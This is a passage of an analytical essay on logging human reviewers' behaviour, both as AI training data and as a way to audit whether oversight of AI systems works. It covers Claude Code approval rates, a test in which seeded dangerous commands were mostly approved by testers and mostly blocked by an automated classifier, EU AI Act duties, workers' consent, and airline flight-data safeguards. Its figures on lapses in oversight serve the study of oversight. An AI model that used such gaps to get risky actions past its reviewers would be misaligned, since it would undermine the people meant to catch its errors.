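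Researchers can deal with much of this by comparing each person only with themselves. If a reviewer's threshold stays the same, dividing all of their preferences by it leaves the order unchanged. But the company then has to know which decisions came from the same person, so it must keep an identifier for each reviewer, though this can be a code instead of a name. The correction also fails if the threshold shifts, as it might when a reviewer gets tired or knows that someone is timing them. Chang and colleagues found that identifying the five most active workers did not improve predictions, so some methods may not need even a code.

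Interruptions are harder to correct for. If one of 25 decisions with a true preference strength of 3 includes a phone call twelve times as long as a normal decision, the mean time rises from 0.33 to about 0.49, and the preference looks like a 2. When decisions normally take five seconds, a one-minute call is enough to do this. A company can discard the longest times, but that also discards the cases where a reviewer needed a minute to think, which may be the ones it most wants to learn from.

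Li and colleagues acknowledge that timing may be unreliable when online workers' attention wanders. They suggest that future systems could use eye tracking to monitor attention and filter out bad data. This might well work, but it would mean pointing a camera at workers' faces to get more accurate timings.

Reading time is another complication because a long document takes longer to read even when it is easy to judge. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method so that small errors in estimated reading time have little effect, and Li and colleagues found that ignoring reading time hardly hurt their results. Code review would be a harder test because reading can take up nearly all of a reviewer's time, and changes range from one line to thousands.

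### Volunteers and direct questions

Everyone in Chang and colleagues' experiment agreed to take part for pay, which suggests that a company could get useful behavioural data without making anyone provide it. The researchers worry that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without consent.

Meta could fairly reply that paid volunteers doing set tasks are a poor substitute for people doing their jobs. The workers in the experiment had to pick a topic from a list, ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on them. The researchers dropped 24 of the original 83 workers for weak or non-committal written summaries, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Engineers will behave differently when they are trying to fix a fault before customers notice it, and Meta wanted that kind of behaviour. But a company can record real work with volunteers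 too. It could pay its own engineers to switch on the recorder for suitable tasks. It would still capture the skill that Zuckerberg valued, though it would miss the work of those who refused.

To learn about doubt in particular, a company could also ask reviewers to mark each change they approve "sure" or "unsure". Both Li and colleagues and Sawarni and colleagues object that ratings and sliders demand extra effort and clutter the screen, whereas timing requires no extra work from the user. This objection is serious for an annotator who makes hundreds of comparisons a day, but weaker for a reviewer who handles a few risky changes, because an extra click is a small part of that job. People do misjudge their own certainty, and some will claim to be sure to look competent. But a reviewer who ticks "unsure", unlike one who only pauses, knows what they have told the company and can explain it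 later.

Chang and colleagues' results don't settle whether mouse-based predictions or stated preferences make better training data. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the language models' scores by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.35 for the mouse-based predictions. But the stated preferences recorded only which answer a worker liked more, while the predictions also included a degree of confidence, which let the researchers give clear cases more weight in training. The researchers attribute the poor result for stated preferences to this missing information, which they could have collected by asking workers how confident they were. They did have workers score answers on a five-point scale, which might show how far apart two answers were, but they have not yet analysed those scores.

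## The case for checking that human oversight works

A company may want records of how its reviewers work even if it never trains a model on them. Organisations that use AI often promise that a person checks what the system does. Policymakers in the United States are making this the default safeguard for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Spatola doubts the assumption that human review is enough to keep a system accountable. If the reviewer approves everything, the promise can do harm, because other people stop looking for mistakes they think the reviewer is catching. So organisations may need to check how their reviewers work, and telemetry is a cheap way to do it.

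### Reviewers who don't review

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several human checks that did little. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia, staff who were supposed to check automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits often sent them out without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume. Spanish police followed the recommendations of a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool was good or that officers had stopped thinking about its recommendations.

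Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In one experiment the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

The best example for defenders of monitoring is probably the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators blamed her distraction, but also found that Uber had no adequate way to detect it. A system that tracked where she was looking might have saved the pedestrian's life.

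In Poland, by contrast, a log of overrides would have shown how seldom advisers intervened, but not that their managers had told them not to. The EDPS warns against scapegoating supervisors for failures like this. When someone misses an alert, it wants the organisation to ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures helped.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies expect of them. The policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and they let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

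This supports testing oversight, but it also gives reason to doubt that monitoring will fix it. If people can't spot an algorithm's errors, recording those people more closely only produces a more detailed account of their failure that identifies them by name.

In an argument that the EDPS summarises, the legal scholar Johann Laux borrows a related idea from democratic theory. Democracies build in safeguards in case officials are dishonest or incompetent, which gives citizens good reason to trust the government. Laux calls for the same "institutionalised distrust" of people who oversee AI. He says an organisation should justify its use of the system, involve several people in important decisions, rotate supervisors, limit each body's powers, let affected people challenge decisions in court, and disclose whether the human oversight is real or symbolic. It should also publish the results of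 any tests of how well the oversight works.

None of these principles calls for recording an individual's keystrokes. They also apply to the company that holds the records, because the managers who read reviewers' logs might be careless or self-interested too. A company adopts only half of Laux's idea if it monitors its reviewers but keeps the results secret.

### How people supervise Claude Code

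Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. The company took this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

The figure alone doesn't show that. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But a developer may turn down a safe plan because they want something else, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a routine command.

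Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between two instructions), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

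Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, so fewer manual approvals need not mean less oversight. But someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

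The figures on experience also compare different kinds of people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

People appear to be involved less often in harder work. Among requests that other companies' software sent to Claude, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes labeled a person as involved when there was none.

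For these results, Claude read the conversations, classified them and grouped similar ones, and Anthropic's researchers did not read them. The analysis of other companies' requests left out groups with too few customers or actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a similar method on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each by who had made it. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The researchers checked the model's classifications against telemetry where they could. For example, more than 90% of the sessions classified as writing or changing code did show code changes.

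This is close to what an auditor needs, because it describes supervision without naming the supervisors, but it still involves a lot of reading. The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task and inferred their occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names and vocabulary. An employer could apply the same method to its own staff and keep the names. Outsiders have trouble checking such figures too, though Anthropic has run a pilot that let outside researchers, including the evaluation organisation METR, examine similar data.

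Developers' own accounts suggest that many who read a coding agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A company with good evidence of careful code review therefore can't assume that the same people are watching what the agent does while it writes the code.

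Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, although heavier use might have explained it. Only 20% of all developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

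### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic had a research firm test whether people would notice a dangerous request. The firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded error, a known mistake placed among ordinary items to see whether the reviewer catches it. Approving the request did nothing, because only the text had changed.

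The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a program that examines each action and blocks those it considers risky, and it stopped 89%. The company's totals show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

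Using both the human check and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic published the result to support a product change, and testers with none of their own work at stake may have been less careful than developers on a real project. Still, these reasons seem unlikely to fully explain such a poor result. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans from 14 August, so many users now see far fewer permission requests. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

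As routine approvals disappear, auditors will lose the records of them and will have to look at the decisions that remain, such as whether someone rejected a plan or stopped the agent. Those decisions are harder to judge from a log than a yes or no to an approval request.

### Checking that feedback is human

Telemetry can also help a company find out whether a person made the judgement at all. An annotator paid by the task can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The company then pays for human judgement but trains its model on another model's output, including any mistakes the two models share. A reviewer who is supposed to approve an agent's proposals could likewise leave that to a second agent.

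Reading the answers doesn't reliably catch this. Wu and colleagues note that AI agents can pass attention checks and write answers that look human. Their own survey offered $6 for a valid response, and they kept 203 of the 583 submissions.

Simple rules removed 122 submissions, including 43 duplicates and five from self-identified bots or language models. Completion times for people recruited through social media and referrals fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. The researchers fitted a statistical curve to each cluster and found that a response taking 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either. They then discarded every response from that channel that took less than 13 minutes, which removed 251 of the remaining 379. This step removed no responses from Prolific, a paid research platform.

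The researchers used timing to find careless answers of any kind, whether from people or machines. Near the cut-off they must have thrown out some honest people who read quickly. That is acceptable in an anonymous survey, but less so when a worker loses pay over it. Some machine answers also passed the timing check. The researchers then examined suspicious cases by hand and removed seven more responses, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Language models helped to flag cases for this last stage, but the researchers didn't reject any response on a model's flag alone.

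A company could collect more revealing data by recording how annotators enter text. A person writing an explanation usually types in bursts and goes back to change things, while someone copying from a chatbot may paste in three paragraphs at once. To detect this, software needs to record only that a paste occurred and how long the text was, not every keystroke. But a paste may come from the annotator's own notes, or from a chatbot that only corrected the grammar of someone writing in a second language. Annotators who know about the check can also retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

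A short call asking an annotator to explain a few of their choices would be a more direct test. It costs more than counting how often they paste text, but it gives the annotator a chance to respond.

### What the AI Act requires

The law sometimes requires companies to keep records. In the EU, the relevant law is the AI Act, whose oversight and logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives welfare benefits. A coding agent that writes ordinary software isn't on the high-risk list. The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it.

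Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it is working. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It also includes some protections for workers. For example, employers must tell them before using a high-risk system at work.

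The Act requires the log to identify the human checkers only for remote biometric identification systems, which can, for example, compare faces from a street camera with a watchlist. A deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The log must identify these people and record the period of use, the database searched and the input that produced the match.

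Even here, the law requires a record of who confirmed the match, but not of how long they looked at it. None of the three articles requires keystroke logs, screenshots, eye tracking or a record of how far someone scrolled. They don't expressly require deployers to test whether their overseers catch mistakes either. A company that times its reviewers does so by its own choice and has to justify it under data protection law, even if it argues that it can't otherwise know whether oversight is effective.

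The Act may require too little in other ways. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias in the manual, but the deployer decides how much time they have for each case.

### Testing the check without watching the person

Opponents of recording can point to Anthropic's own experiment, which found a serious failure of oversight using only a changed line of text and a yes-or-no answer, without filming the testers or logging their keystrokes. A company that wants to know whether reviewers catch errors can plant some and count how many are caught, or look at what went wrong after real approvals. Both methods measure whether errors get caught, whereas telemetry measures behaviour that may or may not lead to catching them.

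Defenders of telemetry reply that serious failures are too rare to be a reliable way to judge reviewers. Suppose a reviewer handles 5,000 requests a year and five of them are dangerous. A good reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous requests on average will still catch three or fewer of the five about a quarter of the time. A poor one who catches 40% will catch three or more about a third of the time. A company that judged reviewers on a year's results would often confuse the two, even if it learned of every dangerous request that got through.

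Pooling reviewers' results helps the company judge a whole team. A hundred such reviewers would face 500 dangerous requests a year, enough to show whether the team's review works. Pooling helps much less with a disaster that might happen once in ten years. The EDPS adds that checking a sample of past decisions finds harm only after it has happened, and may miss errors in cases outside the sample.

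Seeded errors solve much of the counting problem. With 50 of them a year, the good reviewer would catch about 40 and the poor one about 20, and the poor reviewer would hardly ever match the good one by chance. Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people who rarely see a failure tend to stop looking for one. In airport security, software already inserts fake images of weapons and other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted each one.

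Seeding has limits. A company can plant only the mistakes it has thought of, and an obvious one tests less than a subtle fault in a long code change. The company also has to make sure that a planted error can't do damage if someone approves it. The results don't show why a reviewer missed something. To find out, the company might check the approval log to see how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day, which requires no new recording.

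The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment aid for EU institutions and not a legal test, combines these methods. It suggests tracking how often operators detect errors and override the system, measuring their average reaction time, planting anomalies, and auditing a sample of the logs, for instance 10%. It also suggests a maximum workload for each shift and a way for operators to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. It does not call for screenshots, keystroke records or cameras.

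More detailed telemetry could still be useful for failures that nobody has thought to plant. If a reviewer opened none of the files in a change, a company can ask why without waiting for an accident. But before it treats scrolling or reading time as a measure of good review, it needs evidence that people who scroll further or read longer catch more errors. That evidence can come only from known errors, whether the company planted them or found them later.

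## The case that workers cannot freely agree

A good reason to record reviewers doesn't by itself entitle a company to do so, and companies often justify the recording by saying that the reviewers agreed to it. Unions, data workers' groups and many privacy scholars think such agreements are worth little, because people who need the work will sign whatever comes with it. Their objection applies even when the company is honest and the worker reads the form, understands it and signs willingly, because it concerns what would have happened if the worker had refused.

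An agreement normally counts as consent only if the person has information about what will happen, understands it, can refuse without serious loss, and can change their mind later. Suppose the contract reviewer who approved a code change in two seconds, after scrolling through a tenth of it, had ticked a box on their first day accepting "monitoring for quality and security purposes".

### A box ticked on the first day

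The reviewer knew from that wording that some monitoring would happen, but not that the log would include waiting times and scroll depth, or that a manager might look at these when the contract came up for renewal.

Many data workers are in a similar position. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% thought their employer had made completely clear which metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing. One worker said nobody gave her "straight answers on what was being collected and for what".

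Workers may not know what their work is for. UNI Global Union, a federation of unions, surveyed 206 content moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries for *The People Behind the Screens*. Moderators believed that their labels were training AI to do moderation, but the researchers met nobody whose employer had told them so. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, surveyed 776 people in 100 countries who work through 16 online platforms. A Brazilian worker had recorded webcam videos of their own gestures without knowing whether the client would use them to train a gesture-recognition system.

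A company can fix this fairly easily by telling people more, but it is harder to make sure they understand. The reviewer could read an accurate list of every field in the log and still not guess that a few dozen pauses can show how strongly they preferred one option to another. The company may not know what it will do with the data either, and the reviewer cannot understand a use that nobody has thought of yet. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) point out in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that machine-learning researchers often collect data first and decide later which questions to study with it.

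Critics argue mainly that workers cannot refuse without risking their work. A reviewer who leaves the consent box empty knows, without being threatened, that the company can give the contract to someone else. In Fairwork's platform survey, 58% of workers said online platforms were their main source of income, and only 35% felt secure about those earnings all or most of the time. A quarter of the American data workers relied on public assistance.

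The closest evidence on what happens when data workers refuse concerns consent forms for distressing material. In the American survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign one. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Opting out can also lead to lost pay that the forms don't mention. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that their platform let them switch off the worst content, but that when they did, they often received few or no tasks, and the platform counted them as inactive and didn't pay them.

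These forms cover what workers see, not what companies record about them, so they are only indirect evidence about telemetry. But they do show how a company can offer workers a choice and then take it away through how it assigns work.

Research on monitoring in other jobs is consistent with the claim that workers cannot freely agree. Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts about surveillance at work and interviewed 10 employees and managers. They cite earlier studies in which workers had little power to opt out and little idea how their employers assessed them. In the posts and interviews, people who disliked the monitoring complained to each other, fooled the software or quit. Fooling the software is risky, so it makes more sense for someone who can't openly refuse.

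A reviewer who changes their mind can stop further recording by leaving the job, but the old entries stay in the log, and perhaps in a model already trained on them. To get them deleted, the reviewer would need someone at the company to respond. Fairwork found that 40% of platform workers didn't know of any appeals process. A Peruvian annotator lost access to a client's platform in September 2024, sent several requests for help, and four months later still had no real explanation. A worker who can't get an explanation for a lost account is unlikely to get a recording deleted.

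Better consent forms would therefore inform workers and help them somewhat to understand what they are agreeing to, but would do very little to make them free to refuse or withdraw, because that freedom depends on the job.

### Targets, secrecy and middlemen

Fairwork (2025) assessed Appen, an annotation company whose clients include Amazon and Nvidia, by visiting its site in Cavite in the Philippines, surveying 129 data workers (about 9% of those there) and interviewing 14 people. Appen employed the workers on project contracts with no stated end date. If a client withdrew, they went on unpaid leave until another project turned up. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked there for three years or more, but Appen had not offered them permanent contracts.

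Some projects measured "tool time", the time a worker spent submitting tasks. The software started counting idle time after two minutes without activity. On certain projects, workers had to log eight hours of tool time to get their 30 minutes of paid breaks, and some were afraid to step away from the computer. One annotator said she and her colleagues moved each other's mouse "just to go to the toilet".

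Appen made 15 changes during Fairwork's assessment. By March 2025 it had stopped using Time Doctor, a program that can monitor screens, which suggests that the site could manage without it. It also standardised how recruiters explain the risks of moderating explicit material and ask for consent. Fairwork had finished its survey by then, so it didn't measure whether workers felt freer afterwards. Many had said that they had little real choice but to accept the assignments available, and explaining the risks more clearly doesn't give them another project to choose.

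Speed often determines pay as well. Many moderators told UNI Global Union that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their income. In the American survey, 69% of workers had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of these said the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately. A worker at Telus, a contractor on Google projects, described getting five minutes' pay for a video that took ten minutes to review. Workers paid this way can't refuse to be timed without giving up their pay.

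GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study by the German development agency and the Aapti Institute, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three meetings with people involved in the industry. It lists webcams, attendance records, mouse activity, keystrokes, idle time, speed and accuracy among the things companies may record about data workers. At one firm, a worker under strain had been able to ask a supervisor for a lighter load. Where software replaces the supervisor, workers also lose someone with whom they might have raised objections.

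Confidentiality agreements make it harder for workers to ask a lawyer or a colleague whether a monitoring clause is normal. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached in Colombia declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers blamed the agreements. Some workers may have been busy or distrustful, but a Kenyan labeller who did speak said he couldn't tell even his family about the work. AFP (2025) quotes a worker who said a former employer owed her about $900, but who couldn't name the company because of what she had signed.

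The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to avoid this problem by making workers the researchers. Its organisers, writing for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, say they worked with 17 annotators and moderators from eight countries, who produced essays, films and podcasts about their jobs. Fear affects this research too. The Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) uses pseudonyms to protect the moderators it quotes.

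Outsourcing adds another difficulty, because the company that asks for consent often doesn't decide what to record. UNI Global Union says that technology companies largely set the tools and performance metrics for moderation even when an outsourcing firm employs the moderators. The 160 American workers had 28 employers, one of which, GlobalLogic, took on some of its staff for Google projects through at least seven further subcontractors. One Appen worker recalled that when workers said they couldn't handle the workload, managers replied that "the client is the client". A reviewer who wanted to negotiate over the recording of scroll depth might never deal with anyone who could stop it.

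None of these surveys used a representative sample. Unions and campaign groups find people through their own networks and social media. Unhappy workers are probably more likely to respond there, while the most frightened stay away. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for the industry. The surveys are better evidence that these conditions exist at large suppliers, especially where Fairwork could compare workers' accounts with a company's own documents. They mostly cover annotators and moderators, so they are much weaker evidence about developers who direct coding agents.

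### A second product

Even a worker who could refuse might object to supplying a second product, the recording, for no extra pay. The reviewer probably agreed to their pay without knowing about the recordings. Some other people are paid to be recorded, including the volunteers in Chang and colleagues' experiment on computer mouse and eye movements.

A company could pay reviewers a flat fee for each recorded hour or a royalty whenever it uses the recordings. Both have the same problem, which is that one person's data is worth very little by itself. Suppose recordings from 10,000 reviewers together add $10 million to a company's profits, an average of $1,000 each. If one reviewer refuses, the model will be almost exactly as good, so the company has no reason to offer that person anything like $1,000. But the company would lose the whole $10 million if all 10,000 refused together.

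This is an argument for bargaining as a group, or for a cooperative that owns its members' recordings and licenses them to AI companies. Workers have pooled data before. Sum and colleagues mention the Shipt calculator, which researchers built with groups of gig workers so that the workers could share pay records and expose disparities. But Fairwork found no evidence of collective governance or bargaining at any of the 16 online platforms it rated.

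Payment creates problems of its own. To pay royalties, a company has to know whose recordings it used, so it has to keep identities attached to data it might otherwise have anonymized. A flat fee avoids this, but if it is paid by the hour, it rewards people for working slowly. Neither form of payment helps the colleague or patient whose message happens to be on the screen.

Money can also make refusal harder. The American data workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, so $1,000 would be more than two weeks' pay. Someone behind on rent may accept recording for that amount that they would otherwise find intolerable. This is a reason to worry about very intrusive recording, but a weak reason to pay nothing, since poor workers would then be recorded just the same and have less money.

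Some workers' larger fear is that the recordings will help replace them. In the American survey, 52% believed that they were training AI to do other people's jobs, and 36% that they were training it to do their own. These figures measure beliefs, not job losses, and UNI Global Union itself argues that AI changes moderators' work without removing the need for them. But Meta said openly that it wanted agents to do most of the work, and a reviewer's corrections are what an agent would need in order to work with fewer reviewers.

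Individual consent offers little protection here, even when it is entirely voluntary. A reviewer who expects the company to build the model anyway may sensibly take the $1,000. If all the reviewers reason this way, they may all lose jobs worth far more to them.

Defenders of recording can reply that workers have never had a general right to veto automation, and that employees who write manuals or train junior colleagues also make themselves easier to replace. This is a good argument against giving workers a veto, but a weaker one for hiding the purpose of the recording, because workers who know they are training a replacement can at least bargain over it or look for other work.

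### Are annotators human subjects?

Researchers at American universities often have to meet a stricter standard of consent than employers do, but only if the people they study count as human subjects. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulations on human subjects research, an institutional review board must review each study or certify that it is exempt. The rule applies to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it.

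Researchers who pay online workers to label data have mostly not reported any ethics review. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers using crowdworkers at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, of which only 14 mentioned review or an exemption. Some scholars and universities think all of these workers are human subjects, while others think they hardly ever are.

The rule defines a human subject as a living person *about* whom a researcher obtains information. Kaushik and colleagues argue that an ordinary label comes *from* the annotator but is about something else, such as whether a sentence contains a verb. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one too. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them human subjects. An annotator who performs the same task should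 have the same status, as an extra member of the research team.

Workers are human subjects when researchers study them. In one experiment, some workers wrote questions about a passage for a fixed fee, while others could earn a bonus for each question that fooled an AI model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to learn how the payment arrangement affected the workers' behaviour.

Telemetry moves annotation towards this second kind of study. The reviewer's "accept" is a judgement about code, but the two seconds and the scroll depth are facts about the reviewer. A university team that used them to learn how people supervise agents would be studying human subjects. The case is less clear if the team uses the two seconds only to decide how much weight to give the approval as training data. The aim is then a better model, but the method estimates how sure the reviewer was, so there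 is a good case for treating this too as information about the reviewer.

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole in the review requirement. One team can collect data from workers, replace their names with codes and publish it without studying the workers at all. A second team can then use the data to study the workers without contacting them. In a similar case, several teams published question-answering datasets with coded worker identities, and another team later used them to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text. Possibly none of these studies needed review, although a single team doing both parts would have. Kaushik and colleagues propose requiring review when researchers plan to release such data, and having boards consider related studies together.

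If a board were involved, it would look at how the researchers treated the reviewer as well as what they did with the data. Under the Common Rule, informed consent normally includes telling people that taking part is voluntary and that they can stop at any time without penalty. Some low-risk studies are exempt, for example if nobody can readily identify the participants, or if disclosing their responses couldn't reasonably damage their employability. A named record of a two-second approval could easily damage a reviewer's employability, so a team seeking an exemption would have a strong reason to remove the name.

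These requirements wouldn't cover most companies, because improving a product doesn't usually count as research under the rule, and many companies aren't bound by it anyway. Kaushik and colleagues don't want to widen the definition to cover every annotator, and think labour law and workplace rules should protect the rest. A company could still apply the test that research ethics uses for refusal, by offering the reviewer the same tasks at the same pay with the recorder switched off.

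### Adults with other options

Defenders of recording point out that adults often accept monitored jobs. Cashiers work under cameras, and most people think cashiers can decide for themselves whether to take the job. Many data workers also have good reasons to want their jobs. In the American survey, respondents valued working from home and setting their own hours, and some had illnesses or caring duties that ruled out most other work. Many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

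This reply fits employees in fairly secure jobs who knew about the recording when they applied, such as a staff reviewer whose approvals the company logs for audits. It fits Meta's engineers less well, because most of them had presumably taken their jobs before the tracking programme existed. It fits home-based annotators with few alternatives worst, because the people who value the work most are the least able to refuse its conditions.

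Skilled contractors may be able to go elsewhere. A practising doctor who grades chatbot answers for Mercor in the evenings can stop and still have a medical career. Of the American data workers, 55% had at least one other job. But a degree doesn't guarantee other work. One worker with a PhD said that companies take advantage of people whose qualifications are "not viable in the job market", and another said that confidentiality agreements made it hard to describe the work on a résumé. The reply that workers can leave holds for professionals with a separate income, and for developers whom other companies want to hire, as long as those companies record less.

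The objection about paternalism is harder for the critics to answer. If no worker could validly consent to recording, a well-paid engineer would not be allowed to sell recordings of their work, and an hourly contractor would not be allowed to use screenshots as proof of their hours, even if they wanted to. Sum and colleagues describe workers who track their own activity to hold employers and customers accountable.

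Critics can answer that a minimum wage also stops people from accepting terms they might choose, partly because one person's acceptance puts pressure on others. The comparison is fair for annotators competing for tasks, since each worker who accepts the webcam makes it harder for the next to refuse. But it doesn't fit volunteers whose colleagues can refuse without losing anything, so a ban that covered them would be hard to defend.

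The recording also isn't necessarily wrong just because consent is invalid. A company might still need an approval log for security, and European law, which is wary of employees' consent, lets employers rely on other legal grounds. The reviewer would then lose even the formal right to withhold consent. Even if critics are right about consent, they still have to say what else should limit the recording.

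## The case for recording under agreed protections

A middle position would let a company collect telemetry once workers have negotiated the terms, together or through representatives, and nobody can use the records against the people in them. Critics of individual consent could accept this because the terms would be set by someone stronger than the individual worker. Some employers already do part of this. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says in Bussewitz (2026), *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you*, that many employers with surveillance tools use them openly and let employee boards review them.

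### Pilots and their flight data

Airlines have the most developed arrangement of this kind. An airliner's recorder can store over 2,000 measurements, most of them once a second, including speed, altitude, bank angle and flap position. Many US airlines analyse these data from routine flights in programmes called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The data show in detail how the crew flew, though they contain no voices or faces.

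*Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), published by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, describes a model programme. Software flags events such as a descent of more than 1,000 feet a minute on approach, and hides anything that could identify the crew. A team that includes pilots' representatives then reviews the flagged events. Only a gatekeeper, typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can find out who was flying. If the team wants to ask the crew what happened, the gatekeeper has to agree and normally contacts them. The team has seven business days to check the data. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details, so that even the gatekeeper can no longer trace the crew.

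A gatekeeper's call to the crew matters because flight data can mislead. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, points out in *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs* that a crew may have descended unusually fast because air traffic control cleared them to. A log showing that a reviewer approved a change in two seconds could mislead in the same way if the reviewer had already read the change in another window. A gatekeeper chosen by the reviewers could phone the reviewer, learn this, and close the matter without giving a manager their name.

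Airlines and the FAA each limit punishment based on FOQA data. The FAA's model plan includes a company policy that no pilot "shall ever be subject to disciplinary or other pejorative action" because of FOQA data, and the airline also writes this policy into its agreement with the union. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots' unions had said they would stop taking part without such a rule. In return, airlines must give the FAA aggregate data, and the FAA can withdraw its approval from an airline that fails to correct a danger found in its own data.

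IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has written a stricter template, the *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023). The whole monitoring group, including union representatives, must agree before anyone identifies a crew. Interviews are voluntary, and the airline may not punish a pilot for declining one. The airline can ask a pilot to retrain, but the training can't be a test and no record goes on the pilot's file. Both sides audit compliance, and either can revoke the agreement if the other misuses the data.

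### What the flight programmes achieved

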